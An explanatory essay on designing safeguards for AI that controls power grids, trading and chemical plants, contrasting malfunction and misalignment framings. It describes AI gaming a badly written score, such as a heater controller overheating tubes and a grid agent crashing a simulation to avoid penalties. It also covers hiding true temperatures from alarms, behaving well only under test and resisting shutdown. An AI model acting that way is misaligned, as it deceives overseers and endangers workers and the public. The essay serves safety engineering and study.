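# Malfunction or misalignment: two ways to design safeguards for AI that controls infrastructure

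## What AI controls in grids, markets and plants, and two explanations of the same bad command

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise the people who run power grids, trade on exchanges and operate industrial plants, and in a few places they send commands directly to the equipment. Anyone designing safeguards for such a system has to make an assumption about how it could go wrong. Under the *malfunction framing*, the designer assumes that the AI is a component that sometimes gives wrong output or none, like a faulty pump or thermometer. Under the *misalignment framing*, the designer assumes that the AI may competently pursue a goal its operators did not intend. A second, identical AI on standby helps if the first one crashes, but not if both have learned the same wrong goal. Some engineers try to avoid choosing between the framings by building safeguards that work whatever the cause.

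### Feedback loops and the three places for AI

Most automatic control rests on a feedback loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the setpoint), and the controller then moves a valve or a motor to close the gap. The commonest industrial type is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the controller's output is

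u = Kₚ·e + Kᵢ·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt

so the correction depends on the present gap, on the gap accumulated so far and on how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop. Nothing in the formula checks whether the measurement is true, and a PID controller with a faulty thermometer will steer steadily to the wrong temperature.

*Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as valves, pumps and generators. Within it, AI can advise a person who makes the decision, set targets that ordinary controllers carry out, or directly operate equipment such as a valve or circuit breaker. These roles describe how engineers have connected the AI, not what kind of model it is, and one model can move between roles.

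### Power grids

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. The frequency of the alternating current, nominally 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country, falls when consumers draw more power than generators supply and rises when they draw less. Controllers on individual generators react to a drop within seconds. A central computer then adjusts the output targets of selected units to restore the frequency. Human dispatchers decide, minutes to days ahead, which power stations should run. Protective relays work separately. Each relay measures the current or voltage on a line and automatically opens a circuit breaker when the reading leaves its safe range.

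Most AI on grids is still advisory. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes American utilities using it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. Uneven outputs and the lack of an audit trail hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden's publication that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. In September 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, was using the WeatherNext 2 weather model to forecast load. *Resilient, Reliable, Ready* (Smith, 2026), published by the company that sells the model, reports that the utility aims to save up to $3 million a year on its exposure to spot-market prices.

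Other advisers work closer to the control room. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, a language model coupled to a grid simulation and meant to help operators with problems such as floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. China Daily (2025) reported that a dispatcher in Jiaxing, in eastern China, handled a line fault in July 2025 with the help of an AI "virtual chief dispatcher" named Qihang, hours after a typhoon made landfall. A specialist told Dialogue Earth that AI on China's grids mostly assists with decisions.

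The American company NextEra has gone a step further, towards using software to set targets. Its Optos Composer software computes a coordinated plan for generation, fuel, operating reserves and storage, and operating teams then act on it. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, puts the company's savings from optimised dispatch at $20 million.

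AI also controls some grid equipment directly, on a small scale. In Xinchang County, near Jiaxing, the regional grid company is piloting a dispatch agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the highest score. On 12 June 2026, solar output surged and local power began to flow backwards up the network. The agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of five lines, and the reverse flow ended, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The lines ran at 10 and 35 kilovolts, so they were part of the local distribution network, not the high-voltage backbone. Xinhua does not report what limits the company had placed on the agent's commands, which is the most important detail for anyone designing safeguards.

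### Exchanges

Traders on an exchange send orders to buy or sell at stated prices. The exchange's computer keeps unfilled orders in a list, the order book, and typically pairs each new order with the best-priced order on the other side, taking the earliest first when prices tie. The market price is the price of the latest trade. It has no setpoint, because nobody chooses a target price and steers the market towards it. Each firm controls only its own orders. Brokers check the size and price of orders before passing them on, and the exchange can impose a *trading halt*, a pause that its rules trigger when a price moves by a set amount.

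The same three roles exist in markets. A model may forecast prices for a human trader. It may choose how many shares a fund should hold by the end of the day, and leave a simpler program to split the purchase into small orders. Or it may send and cancel orders itself, faster than any person could review them. Trading firms guard their methods, so much less is publicly known about which models do what in markets than in grids and plants. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, name financial services and energy management among the settings where the reliability of AI agents may matter most, because an agent can do damage before a person can step in.

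### Industrial plants

A refinery or chemical plant runs many feedback loops at once, each with an *operating envelope*, the range of temperatures, pressures or flows considered safe. Hazardous processes also have *safety trips*, which are separate from normal control and automatically bring the plant to a *safe state* when a measurement crosses a limit. In a safe state, the process does no harm. For example, a safety trip on a heater cuts off the fuel.

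Engineers commonly sort a plant's computers into the levels of the Purdue Model, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the company's office network at the top. Nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, used these levels in their joint guidance of December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. A condensed version of their table of established and potential uses of AI follows.

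| Level | What is there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train predictive models; spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process or line | Lightweight pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and supervisory software for one process | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
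| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and stored plant data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computing | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data together, including threat detection |

Predictive models run close to the machinery, while language models are used closer to office work, often on data that has left the plant network. In most rows, a person still takes the action. The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which influences control directly. They urge caution with active AI because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also list among the risks that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

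Two deployments go well beyond the examples in the table. One is at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker. The fullest account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report published with support from Yokogawa, which supplied the AI. Operators of one purification tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Engineers trained a reinforcement-learning model on a simulator of the tower. For the next six months, operators read the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Then the engineers let the model move the valves itself. In early 2022 it ran the tower for 35 days without operators taking over, and over the following year it cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control.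 Yokogawa (2023) called the plant's formal adoption of the system a world first for direct control by reinforcement learning. The model has been in routine use for more than four years. Rule-based limits constrain it, the older alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions) remain active, and operators can switch it off.

The newer deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several reinforcement-learning agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and solvent use and about 5 per cent in electricity, with a detailed evaluation still under way. All of these figures come from the supplier, its customers or coverage that the supplier supported. They are plausible, and four years of routine production at ENEOS is real evidence of reliability, but the figures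 don't measure how the controllers behave in a rare emergency.

### Predictors, reinforcement-learning controllers and language-model agents

The deployments above involve three different kinds of AI, and the two framings do not fit them equally well.

A trained predictor, such as a load forecaster, learns by adjusting its internal numbers to minimise its average error on past examples. The error might be the squared difference between forecast and actual load. In use, the predictor takes in data and outputs a number. It does not choose among actions by their consequences, so the malfunction framing covers nearly everything that can go wrong with it, namely bad input data or conditions unlike those in training. A predictor can still have the wrong target. For example, a maintenance model trained on repair records learns when crews made repairs, which is not quite when machines wore out. A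 sound forecast may also feed an optimiser that does have an objective, and the designer then has to examine the optimiser as well.

A reinforcement-learning controller does choose actions by their consequences. Training searches for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the score at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later scores count a little less. Engineers write the formula for r. Whatever they leave out of it has no weight, however obvious it would be to a human operator. Such a controller can break down like any other component, and it can also work perfectly towards a badly written score. Here both framings apply, and there is at least a formula that someone can read and correct.

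A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look up data, run programs or issue commands. It has no single formula of this kind. Its operators state the task in words, and how the agent acts on them depends on training that even its developers cannot fully predict or control, as Bengio and colleagues write. Engineers also usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same alarm may produce different advice on different days. In this respect the agent resembles a component with a failure rate. But it can also carry out a plan of many steps, which makes the misalignment framing harder to dismiss than it is for a load forecaster. *Large Language Model-based power dispatch agent*, by Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, reviews proposals to use such agents to dispatch power. In the deployments described above, by contrast, language models advise, and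 the AI that directly controls equipment was trained by reinforcement learning.

### One overheated heater, two explanations

A fired heater in a refinery burns gas around steel tubes that carry oil. The oil has to leave at a set temperature, say 370°C. If the tubes run too hot for long, the steel slowly stretches and thins, and a tube can split and pour oil into the fire. Suppose an AI sets the fuel flow, and after a month it is overheating the tubes by holding the fuel valve 75 per cent open when 60 per cent would be safe.

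In one explanation, the thermometer at the outlet has drifted and now reads 30 degrees low. When the oil is at 400°C, the AI receives a reading of 370°C and leaves the fuel flow unchanged, which would be the right response if the reading were correct. Operators can fix this by replacing the thermometer, and then perhaps adding two more and using the middle of the three readings, so that one drifting thermometer can't cause the same error.

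In the other version, every instrument is accurate. The engineers scored the AI on throughput, the tonnes of oil heated per hour, without penalizing wear on the tubes. More fuel lets the plant heat more oil to the same 370°C, but it also makes the tube walls hotter. If F is throughput and W is wear, the engineers wanted a score like r = F − λW, where λ is the weight given to wear, but they wrote r = F. Since F rises with fuel, the AI scores best at the highest fuel flow that other limits permit, and it has found that flow. This is a simple case of *specification gaming*, meeting the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. The remedy is to penalize wear in the score or set a firm cap on tube temperature, retrain the AI, and look for whatever else the score leaves out.

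An investigator with only the log of valve commands could not tell the two versions apart, because the command is 75 per cent in both. A second, accurate thermometer at the outlet would distinguish them, because its reading would differ from the first one's only if the first sensor had drifted. The two versions also need different remedies. Three accurate thermometers would not change the behaviour of the throughput-seeking AI, and a penalty for wear would do little for the AI with a false temperature reading if it estimates wear from that same reading.

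The throughput version requires no deception and little intelligence; a crude optimiser would end up at the same valve position. The misalignment framing covers cases like this and much worse ones. Bengio and colleagues write that a misaligned system might give false information, conceal undesirable actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. In the heater example, an agent might learn to keep the reported tube temperature just below the alarm level while the real temperature climbed. A designer can plan for such behaviour without believing that it is likely. Both framings are assumptions that people adopt before an accident, when nobody knows which explanation will turn out to be correct.

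### A disputed boundary

The throughput version could be classed as another malfunction, since the engineers made a mistake and the plant did not do what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, gives this view some support. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both "reliability challenges", such as invented facts and faulty code, and "loss of control", where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

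Their definitions also overlap. They define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended, and misalignment as a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users or society. The throughput-seeking heater controller is both unreliable and misaligned under these definitions.

The same paper nonetheless distinguishes loss of control from present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. It argues that loss of control would require far greater capabilities, the use of those capabilities to undermine oversight, and a setting that offers the opportunity. Its examples of critical settings include energy grids and financial systems. The common heading seems to reflect a contrast with malicious use, since usually no person meant any harm when an AI malfunctions. But the paper also discusses people who might deliberately direct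 an AI to undermine human control, which blurs that contrast. Sorting by human intent may be good enough for a policymaker, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to choose between adding a third thermometer and changing the scoring formula.

Summaries can blur the distinction further. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes malfunctions as cases where AI systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters". That describes the drifted sensor quite well, but the throughput-seeking AI may never leave its permitted range of valve positions, and it has not failed by its own score.

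Some cases are hard to classify as either malfunction or misalignment. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Bengio and colleagues classify this as misalignment because the agent learned the wrong goal. Yet they also list failure on unfamiliar inputs, such as a moved coin, as a reliability problem. Misalignment seems the better label because the agent still navigated competently, though to the wrong place. A heater controller trained only on clean tubes could fail in the same way once deposits built up inside them, and competent engineers might well disagree about whether that was malfunction or misalignment.

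In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or database that an agent will read. These attacks are also hard to classify, because the hijacked agent may work flawlessly while pursuing the attacker's goal. Bengio and colleagues discuss them under reliability, but they also fit the misalignment framing, which covers any goal the operators did not intend, regardless of its source.

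## The case for treating AI as a component that can fail

Pumps, valves and thermometers all eventually fail, and engineers have spent decades working out how to run dangerous processes safely despite this. Their method, called *functional safety*, covers any safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment operating correctly. Its central standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. People who adopt the malfunction framing see an AI controller as another part that can fail, and they think it makes sense to extend a method that already works.

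### From a list of hazards to a tested trip

One example is the fired heater described earlier, in which overheated tubes can split and pour oil into the fire. The figures are illustrative.

Engineers begin by listing hazards. They go through the plant section by section with prompt words such as "more", "less" and "none", and ask what would follow from more fuel, less oil or no air. More fuel leads to hotter tubes, and eventually to a fire. Next they estimate how often each hazard begins, usually from records of similar equipment. For example, they might estimate that the fuel control fails open once every five years.

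They then assign *protective layers*, safeguards that should each stop the accident if the others fail. The heater has an alarm that prompts operators to cut the fuel by hand, and a safety trip that cuts it automatically. Each layer needs a reliability target. If operators respond in time nine times out of ten, they miss one overheating every 50 years. If the company will tolerate one tube fire in 10,000 years, the trip can fail at most one in 200 times that the plant needs it. Engineers call this rate, 0.005, the trip's *probability of failure on demand*. The calculation holds only if the operators and the trip do not fail for the same reason.

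The last step is to prove that the trip meets its target. A shut-off valve can stick without anyone noticing until the next test. If such hidden failures occur λ times a year and crews test the valve every T years, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, so

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If the valve sticks once in 100 years and crews test it every year, the result is 0.005, and the trip just meets its target. If the company saves money by testing every two years, the figure doubles and the trip no longer qualifies. Engineers also analyse the design on paper, for example by using a fault tree to trace an accident back to the combinations of failed parts that could cause it.

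### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 groups targets for how rarely a safety function must fail into four bands, called *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The target is a probability of failure per demand if the plant needs the function no more than once a year, as with some automatic shutdowns, and a failure rate per hour if the function acts more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
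|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The heater's trip, at 0.005, needs SIL 2.

These numbers suit hardware, which wears out and breaks at a roughly known rate. A software bug, by contrast, produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions recur, until someone fixes it. For software, the levels therefore mainly govern how engineers work, with higher levels requiring stricter methods of specification, design, review and testing. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes the version of this approach used in British nuclear plants. The builders have to show excellence at every stage of production, and independent assessors then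 examine whether the finished system is fit for its purpose.

Tests can also support a figure for failure probability. If a component passes all of n tests, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. Supporting the heater trip's 0.005 would take about 600 tests without a failure, and supporting a claim of SIL 4 would take at least 30,000. The rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the component will meet in service, which is easy to arrange for a valve that only has to close.

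### Why a trained model strains the method

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the classical method relies heavily on predictability: engineers know how each part behaves, and the same input gives the same output. A large neural network has no line-by-line design to compare with a specification, and its developers discover many of its abilities only after training. A company that rents a language model from a supplier may not control when the model changes.

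AI components usually lack a full specification because, as Adelard observes, if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write ordinary software to produce it. In practice the training data becomes the specification, whether or not it matches what the designers intended.

A trained model is also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer who corrects a bug in ordinary software can usually show that the rest of the program still behaves as before. Retraining a model to remove one error can change its behaviour on any input and is likely to introduce new errors, so engineers have to repeat all of their tests. Those tests are also less informative. Engineers test ordinary software mainly at values just above and below each limit, because they can predict how it behaves in between. A trained model can fail on an input even if it passed every test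 on similar inputs.

As a compromise, Adelard treats an AI's failures as random. Strictly speaking, they are systematic, like bugs, because particular inputs cause them, but nobody can list those inputs, so treating the failures as random is more practical. Engineers can then include the AI in the method, but this doesn't give them a figure for how often it fails. Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software, whether per demand or per year, in all but the simplest applications.

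Standards bodies have begun to adapt to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. According to Adelard's summary, it covers three ways of combining AI with functional safety. For the heater, an AI might be part of the trip itself, an ordinary trip might guard against an AI that controls the fuel, or engineers might use AI to help develop the trip. The report also covers techniques for verifying AI and limiting the harm it can do. It extends the method of IEC 61508, keeping its terms and general approach.

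### The nuclear regulators' four regions

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). Its principles are not binding. The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts.

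| | AI assists human decisions | AI acts with human supervision or with little or no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1: more freedom to deploy | Region 2: less time for people to respond to a fault |
| Failure could have a significant effect | Region 3: for example, AI that helps design or maintain safety systems; people can check its output before using it | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection; the AI has to work, or sturdier systems have to limit the damage |

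The upper row is less reassuring than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that operates no controls analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, some of those trips shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

For riskier uses, the regulators prefer simplicity because engineers can analyse how a simple device fails. In many applications, an effective approach may be to surround the AI with the simplest possible technology that stops unknown failures from causing harm. For instance, conventional hardware or software can limit the AI's output to a range in which every value is safe. Engineers then have to trust the surrounding system, but can rely much less on the AI. Sometimes it is better to use no AI. The regulators also accept that an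 unreliable AI can be worth using. If a robot takes over work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling hazardous material, the reduced radiation dose to workers may far outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the box.

In the paper, the regulators write that there is currently no way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail as part of a larger system. They add that for most AI systems, testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of safety. The figure that the heater calculation depended on is therefore unavailable, or at least the part of it that would describe the AI.

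The regulators come close to discussing an AI's goals in one passage, where they expect developers to be able to verify that safety is the top priority in its decision-making algorithms. They also ask how operators will confirm, after deployment, that its decisions still match the intended priorities. They raise both points under the heading of safety culture and offer no technique for doing either.

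### Adelard on pathologies and tolerance

It can be hard to say when an AI has failed if nobody has specified what it should do in every case. Adelard deals with this by borrowing terms from medicine. A *pathology* is an unwanted behaviour, such as inventing facts or becoming less accurate as conditions drift away from the training data, that can lead to an error. Its causes lie in the algorithm, the data or the software, and its symptoms are whatever an operator or a monitoring device can observe.

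Different kinds of AI have different pathologies. An image classifier does not invent facts, but it may consistently pick the wrong category because it learned to rely on an irrelevant feature. Some pathologies have no visible symptoms. The obvious example is a wrong answer that looks plausible, which is also the case that matters most to an operator with two minutes to decide. Adelard wants researchers to build a catalogue of pathologies, with prompt words, so that engineers can examine an AI system the way they already examine a chemical plant. No such catalogue exists yet for AI in nuclear plants, and the proposal's value depends on the quality of the catalogue.

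AI components will sometimes fail, so Adelard sees three claims an owner could make to a regulator: the wider system can tolerate the failure, other components or people will prevent it from causing harm, or the AI removes more risk than it adds. Owners can combine these claims to cover different hazards.

Tolerance is the most attractive of these because nobody has to detect the failure. The AI may have no safety role, or no way to affect the equipment that does. Or engineers may be able to show that the system stays safe whatever the AI does. They could cap its output in software, or fit a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow. If the AI adjusts several settings at once, they have to show that every combination is safe, which is realistic only when the range of outputs is simple. Adelard points out that a system with properly bounded outputs would be just as safe with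 a random number generator in place of the AI. The owner therefore still has to show that the AI does something worthwhile.

Adelard's study treats wrong objectives as errors in the requirements. For systems trained by reinforcement learning, engineers have to justify that the score represents what they want. Adelard warns that the goals of highly autonomous systems are extremely susceptible to errors and omissions, and may leave out cases a human reader would find obvious. It expects the use of such systems to remain limited to settings where all their possible behaviour is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space. The malfunction framing can therefore include the throughput-seeking heater controller as a case of a badly written requirement. The study does not develop the case of an AI that hides what it is doing from the people who check it.

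### Ten risks, and one that is missing

The joint guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 addresses owners of critical infrastructure generally, a much wider audience than that of the nuclear papers. Its table lists ten risks. Four concern the model and its data: poor data quality, drift as conditions depart from the training data, lack of explainability, and unreliable or invented output. Two concern the staff, who may face too many false alarms or lose the skill to run the plant by hand. The others are cyberattack, added complexity, poor fit with older equipment, and difficulty complying with regulations that are still changing.

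The agencies never discuss, in the guidance's 25 pages, an AI that competently pursues a goal its operators did not intend. They come closest when they warn that attackers could manipulate an AI to bypass safety measures, and when they ask vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice or "take inappropriate action". An AI with a badly written score could take inappropriate action, but the agencies do not explain why an AI might do so or how an owner would find out.

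The omission affects the remedies. The agencies recommend returning to conventional control when an AI's output falls below set thresholds for performance and safety. A performance threshold would catch a heater controller whose accuracy was drifting, but not the one that maximises throughput, because its performance figures would be excellent. Only a safety threshold would catch that controller, and only if it included the temperature of the tubes. The guidance's fictional example of a sound business case has a similar weakness. An owner wants AI to predict generator failures, and counts the project a success if downtime falls by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. An AI that recommended skipping maintenance could meet both targets for quite a while before a generator broke.

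### "Failure or malfunctioning" in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses similar vocabulary. As adopted in 2024, it defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" people's health and safety or property. The definition matters because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. The drafters seem to have had broken components in mind, and the 2024 wording does not clearly cover an AI that works exactly as its developers built it but pursues the wrong goal, though a court might well decide that "malfunctioning" includes such a case.

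The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment tightened the definition, so AI that only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically high-risk, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. This could prove a poor dividing line, because the heater controller that overheats its tubes is an optimiser. Much will depend on whether regulators judge such a controller by its purpose or by what it can do.

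The amendment also postponed the obligations, many of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a product under EU product law.

### The argument at its strongest

The best reason to treat AI as a component that can fail is that this approach doesn't require anyone to trust the component. Koelemij (2026), who has more than 45 years of experience in process automation, writes in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that process safety starts by assuming every actor can eventually be wrong, whether an operator, a sensor or software. The field learned decades ago that a controller should not be the final protective layer. An engineer who follows this rule has already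 planned for an AI that gives a terrible command, without needing to know why it might give one.

The method also produces requirements that people can test. For example, a technician can use a stopwatch to check that the fuel valve closes within three seconds of the tubes reaching their limit, and an inspector can repeat the check next year. There is no agreed test for whether the controller has unintended goals, and a company that tried to write one would be guessing at the inner workings of a system that its own developers do not fully understand. A plant that devotes money and attention to speculation about motives may also have less left for physical safeguards such as valves.

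Experience also gives this approach some support. Like AI now, software once had no failure rate that engineers could look up. They responded by requiring stricter development methods and keeping simple, independent devices in the most important places. The reinforcement-learning controller at ENEOS Materials follows the same approach. It runs within rule-based limits, and the plant's older alarms and interlocks remain active. Supporters of the malfunction framing can fairly say that the most successful deployment of AI control so far is one they would have recommended.

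The comparison with software is less reassuring than it seems, though. Strict development methods worked for software because engineers could specify it, read it and trace each requirement to a piece of code. Both Adelard and Lee and colleagues find that engineers can't do this with trained models. Only the second half of the earlier response, the use of simple, independent devices, carries over to AI.

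### If nobody can measure the failure rate

The regulators' statement that no method exists is best read as a claim about the conditions that matter for safety. Developers measure the error rates of AI models every day, but it is hard to apply a measured rate to those conditions. Adelard notes that faults and emergencies make up a tiny share of real operating data, so a model may perform worst in the situations where the plant relies on it most. A model with a low error rate on ordinary days could have almost any error rate during a sensor failure.

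Operating experience accumulates slowly. If an AI runs a heater for four years without a dangerous command, then by the same rule as for tests, its owner can be 95 per cent confident only that such commands come less often than about once every 16 months. Supporting the once-in-five-years figure from the heater example would take 15 years without a dangerous command, with the same model and much the same operating conditions throughout. Few AI models stay in service that long without an update.

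Engineers can instead do without the number by assuming that the AI is always trying to overheat the tubes and that the operators never stop it. A fire then starts as soon as the trip fails, so fires can be as frequent as trip failures but no more frequent. If the valve sticks once in 100 years, there could be up to one fire a century, a hundred times more than the company will tolerate. To keep fires to one in 10,000 years, the trip may fail dangerously only once in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is the strict end of SIL 3. Duplicate valves and sensors can make a trip that reliable, but they add to its cost.

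Engineers can therefore still use much of the method, including listing hazards, bounding outputs and calculating targets for the conventional equipment. But they can take no credit for the AI's own reliability, so they cannot count it as a protective layer or use its good record to justify a cheaper trip. This is tolerable for a heater, but less so where no simple device can intervene in time. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) accept that such cases exist and that using AI in some of them would be very hard to justify.

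The worst-case calculation also assumes that the AI cannot interfere with the trip, and that harm happens only beyond the trip's limit. For the heater, the second assumption is weaker. A controller that maximises throughput would settle just below the temperature at which the trip acts, since a shutdown would stop production. The trip would never activate and no dangerous failures of the controller would be recorded, but the tubes would thin faster than the inspection schedule allowed for. Koelemij describes the same pattern in a system that an attacker has corrupted, where small changes that are each plausible together use up the plant's safety margin. Process safety, he writes, has traditionally dealt with accidental failures. That tradition does not cover a controller that keeps working well towards an objective that conflicts with safe operation.

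## The case for planning for a competent system with the wrong goal

An AI controller may competently pursue the wrong objective because engineers gave it a flawed measure of success, because training taught it a goal that matched the intended one only by coincidence, or because it behaves well only when it expects someone to check. People who adopt the misalignment framing plan for all three. Their case requires only that such a system could appear and that safeguards designed for broken parts would fail against it in ways engineers can predict.

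### A score that leaves something out

The heater that overheats its tubes for the sake of throughput is an example of specification gaming, and similar conflicts arise on power grids. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks for testing reinforcement learning, includes one in which six controllers adjust electricity demand on a local network. Their score at each half-hour step is

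r = −(power lost in the lines)

and a separate tally counts the points on the network where the voltage has left its safe band. The two measures conflict, because lowering the losses often pushes voltages towards the edge of the band.

This is partly because the loss in a line is I²R, where I is the current and R is the line's resistance, and the same power needs less current at a higher voltage. Raising the voltage by 5 per cent cuts the loss by about 9 per cent, so a controller that learned from r alone would tend to run the network close to its upper voltage limit. The tally would not show this, because it counts a voltage just inside the band the same as one in the middle.

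*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that an agent whose score is mostly negative might learn to crash the simulated grid early, because a crash ends the run and stops the penalties. The paper offers this as advice to designers and doesn't report it happening. It recommends a score that is positive in most situations. Another option is a fixed penalty for a blackout, but it has to be larger than the penalties the agent would avoid by crashing. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists a controller from 2020 that lost 200 points when the simulated grid failed. If 300 steps remained and the controller lost a point at each one, it would still score higher by crashing.

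### A goal that fitted only the training conditions

Even a correct score can produce a controller with the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as an agent keeping its capabilities in new conditions but pursuing the wrong goal. The agent that ran to the coin's old location is one example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts another, in which an agent that needed keys to open boxes learned to collect keys. It kept collecting them skilfully in a new setting where most were no longer useful.

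A battery controller on a grid could go wrong in the same way. Suppose engineers score it on preventing overloaded lines, and every overload in training comes from evening demand. Keeping the battery full until evening earns a perfect score. A few years later, rooftop solar panels begin to overload the same lines at noon, when the battery needs spare room to absorb the surplus. The controller still fills the battery overnight, as efficiently as ever, so it has no room left by noon. Every part works and the engineers chose the right score, but the training data never distinguished preventing overloads from keeping the battery full until evening.

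### Good behaviour that depends on a test

A system with the wrong goal shows *deceptive alignment* if it behaves as its developers want while it expects them to judge it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that some recent language models can recognise tests and change their behaviour.

This could arise in trading, for example. A firm might test a new trading agent on recorded market data before letting it trade. Nobody in a recording can react to the agent's orders, so if it sends a large order and sees no response, it has a strong clue that the market is not live. Suppose the firm penalises manipulative orders in these tests but scores live trading on profit alone. The policy with the highest total score avoids manipulation in recordings and uses it in the real market when that is profitable.

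An agent can behave well only during tests without understanding deceit. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software recognised emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. People wrote that software deliberately, but a training process that scores tests differently from real use could produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it.

Deceptive alignment undermines failure rates estimated from tests, because those estimates assume that the tests are a fair sample of service. If the system can tell tests from service, no number of clean tests can show how often it would fail in service. Casper and Mindermann argue more generally that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

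### "A controller has no goals"

The argument assumes only that a system consistently optimises some measurable quantity. It doesn't assume that the system has wishes, so it avoids many engineers' objection that a program that moves a valve has none and therefore cannot have the wrong ones. *CoinRun* (2023) shows how to define goal misgeneralisation purely by behaviour, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Let R be the intended score and R′ some other score. In the training conditions, the agent acts as if it is maximising both. When conditions change, it still acts as if it is maximising R′, but no longer R. For the battery, R is the number of overloads prevented and R′ is the charge held until evening.

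Engineers have written down the quantity that many grid controllers optimize. Another 2020 controller in the survey adds up four terms: the costs of redispatch and losses, how close lines are to overload, how far the grid has moved from its reference layout, and spare line capacity. Designers chose the weights on these terms (30, 200, 20 and 3), which physics doesn't determine, and designers can choose badly. A 2021 controller in the same survey used no reward function in training. It estimated the value of a situation from the load on the most heavily loaded line relative to its limit, so its decisions also depended on a measurable quantity.

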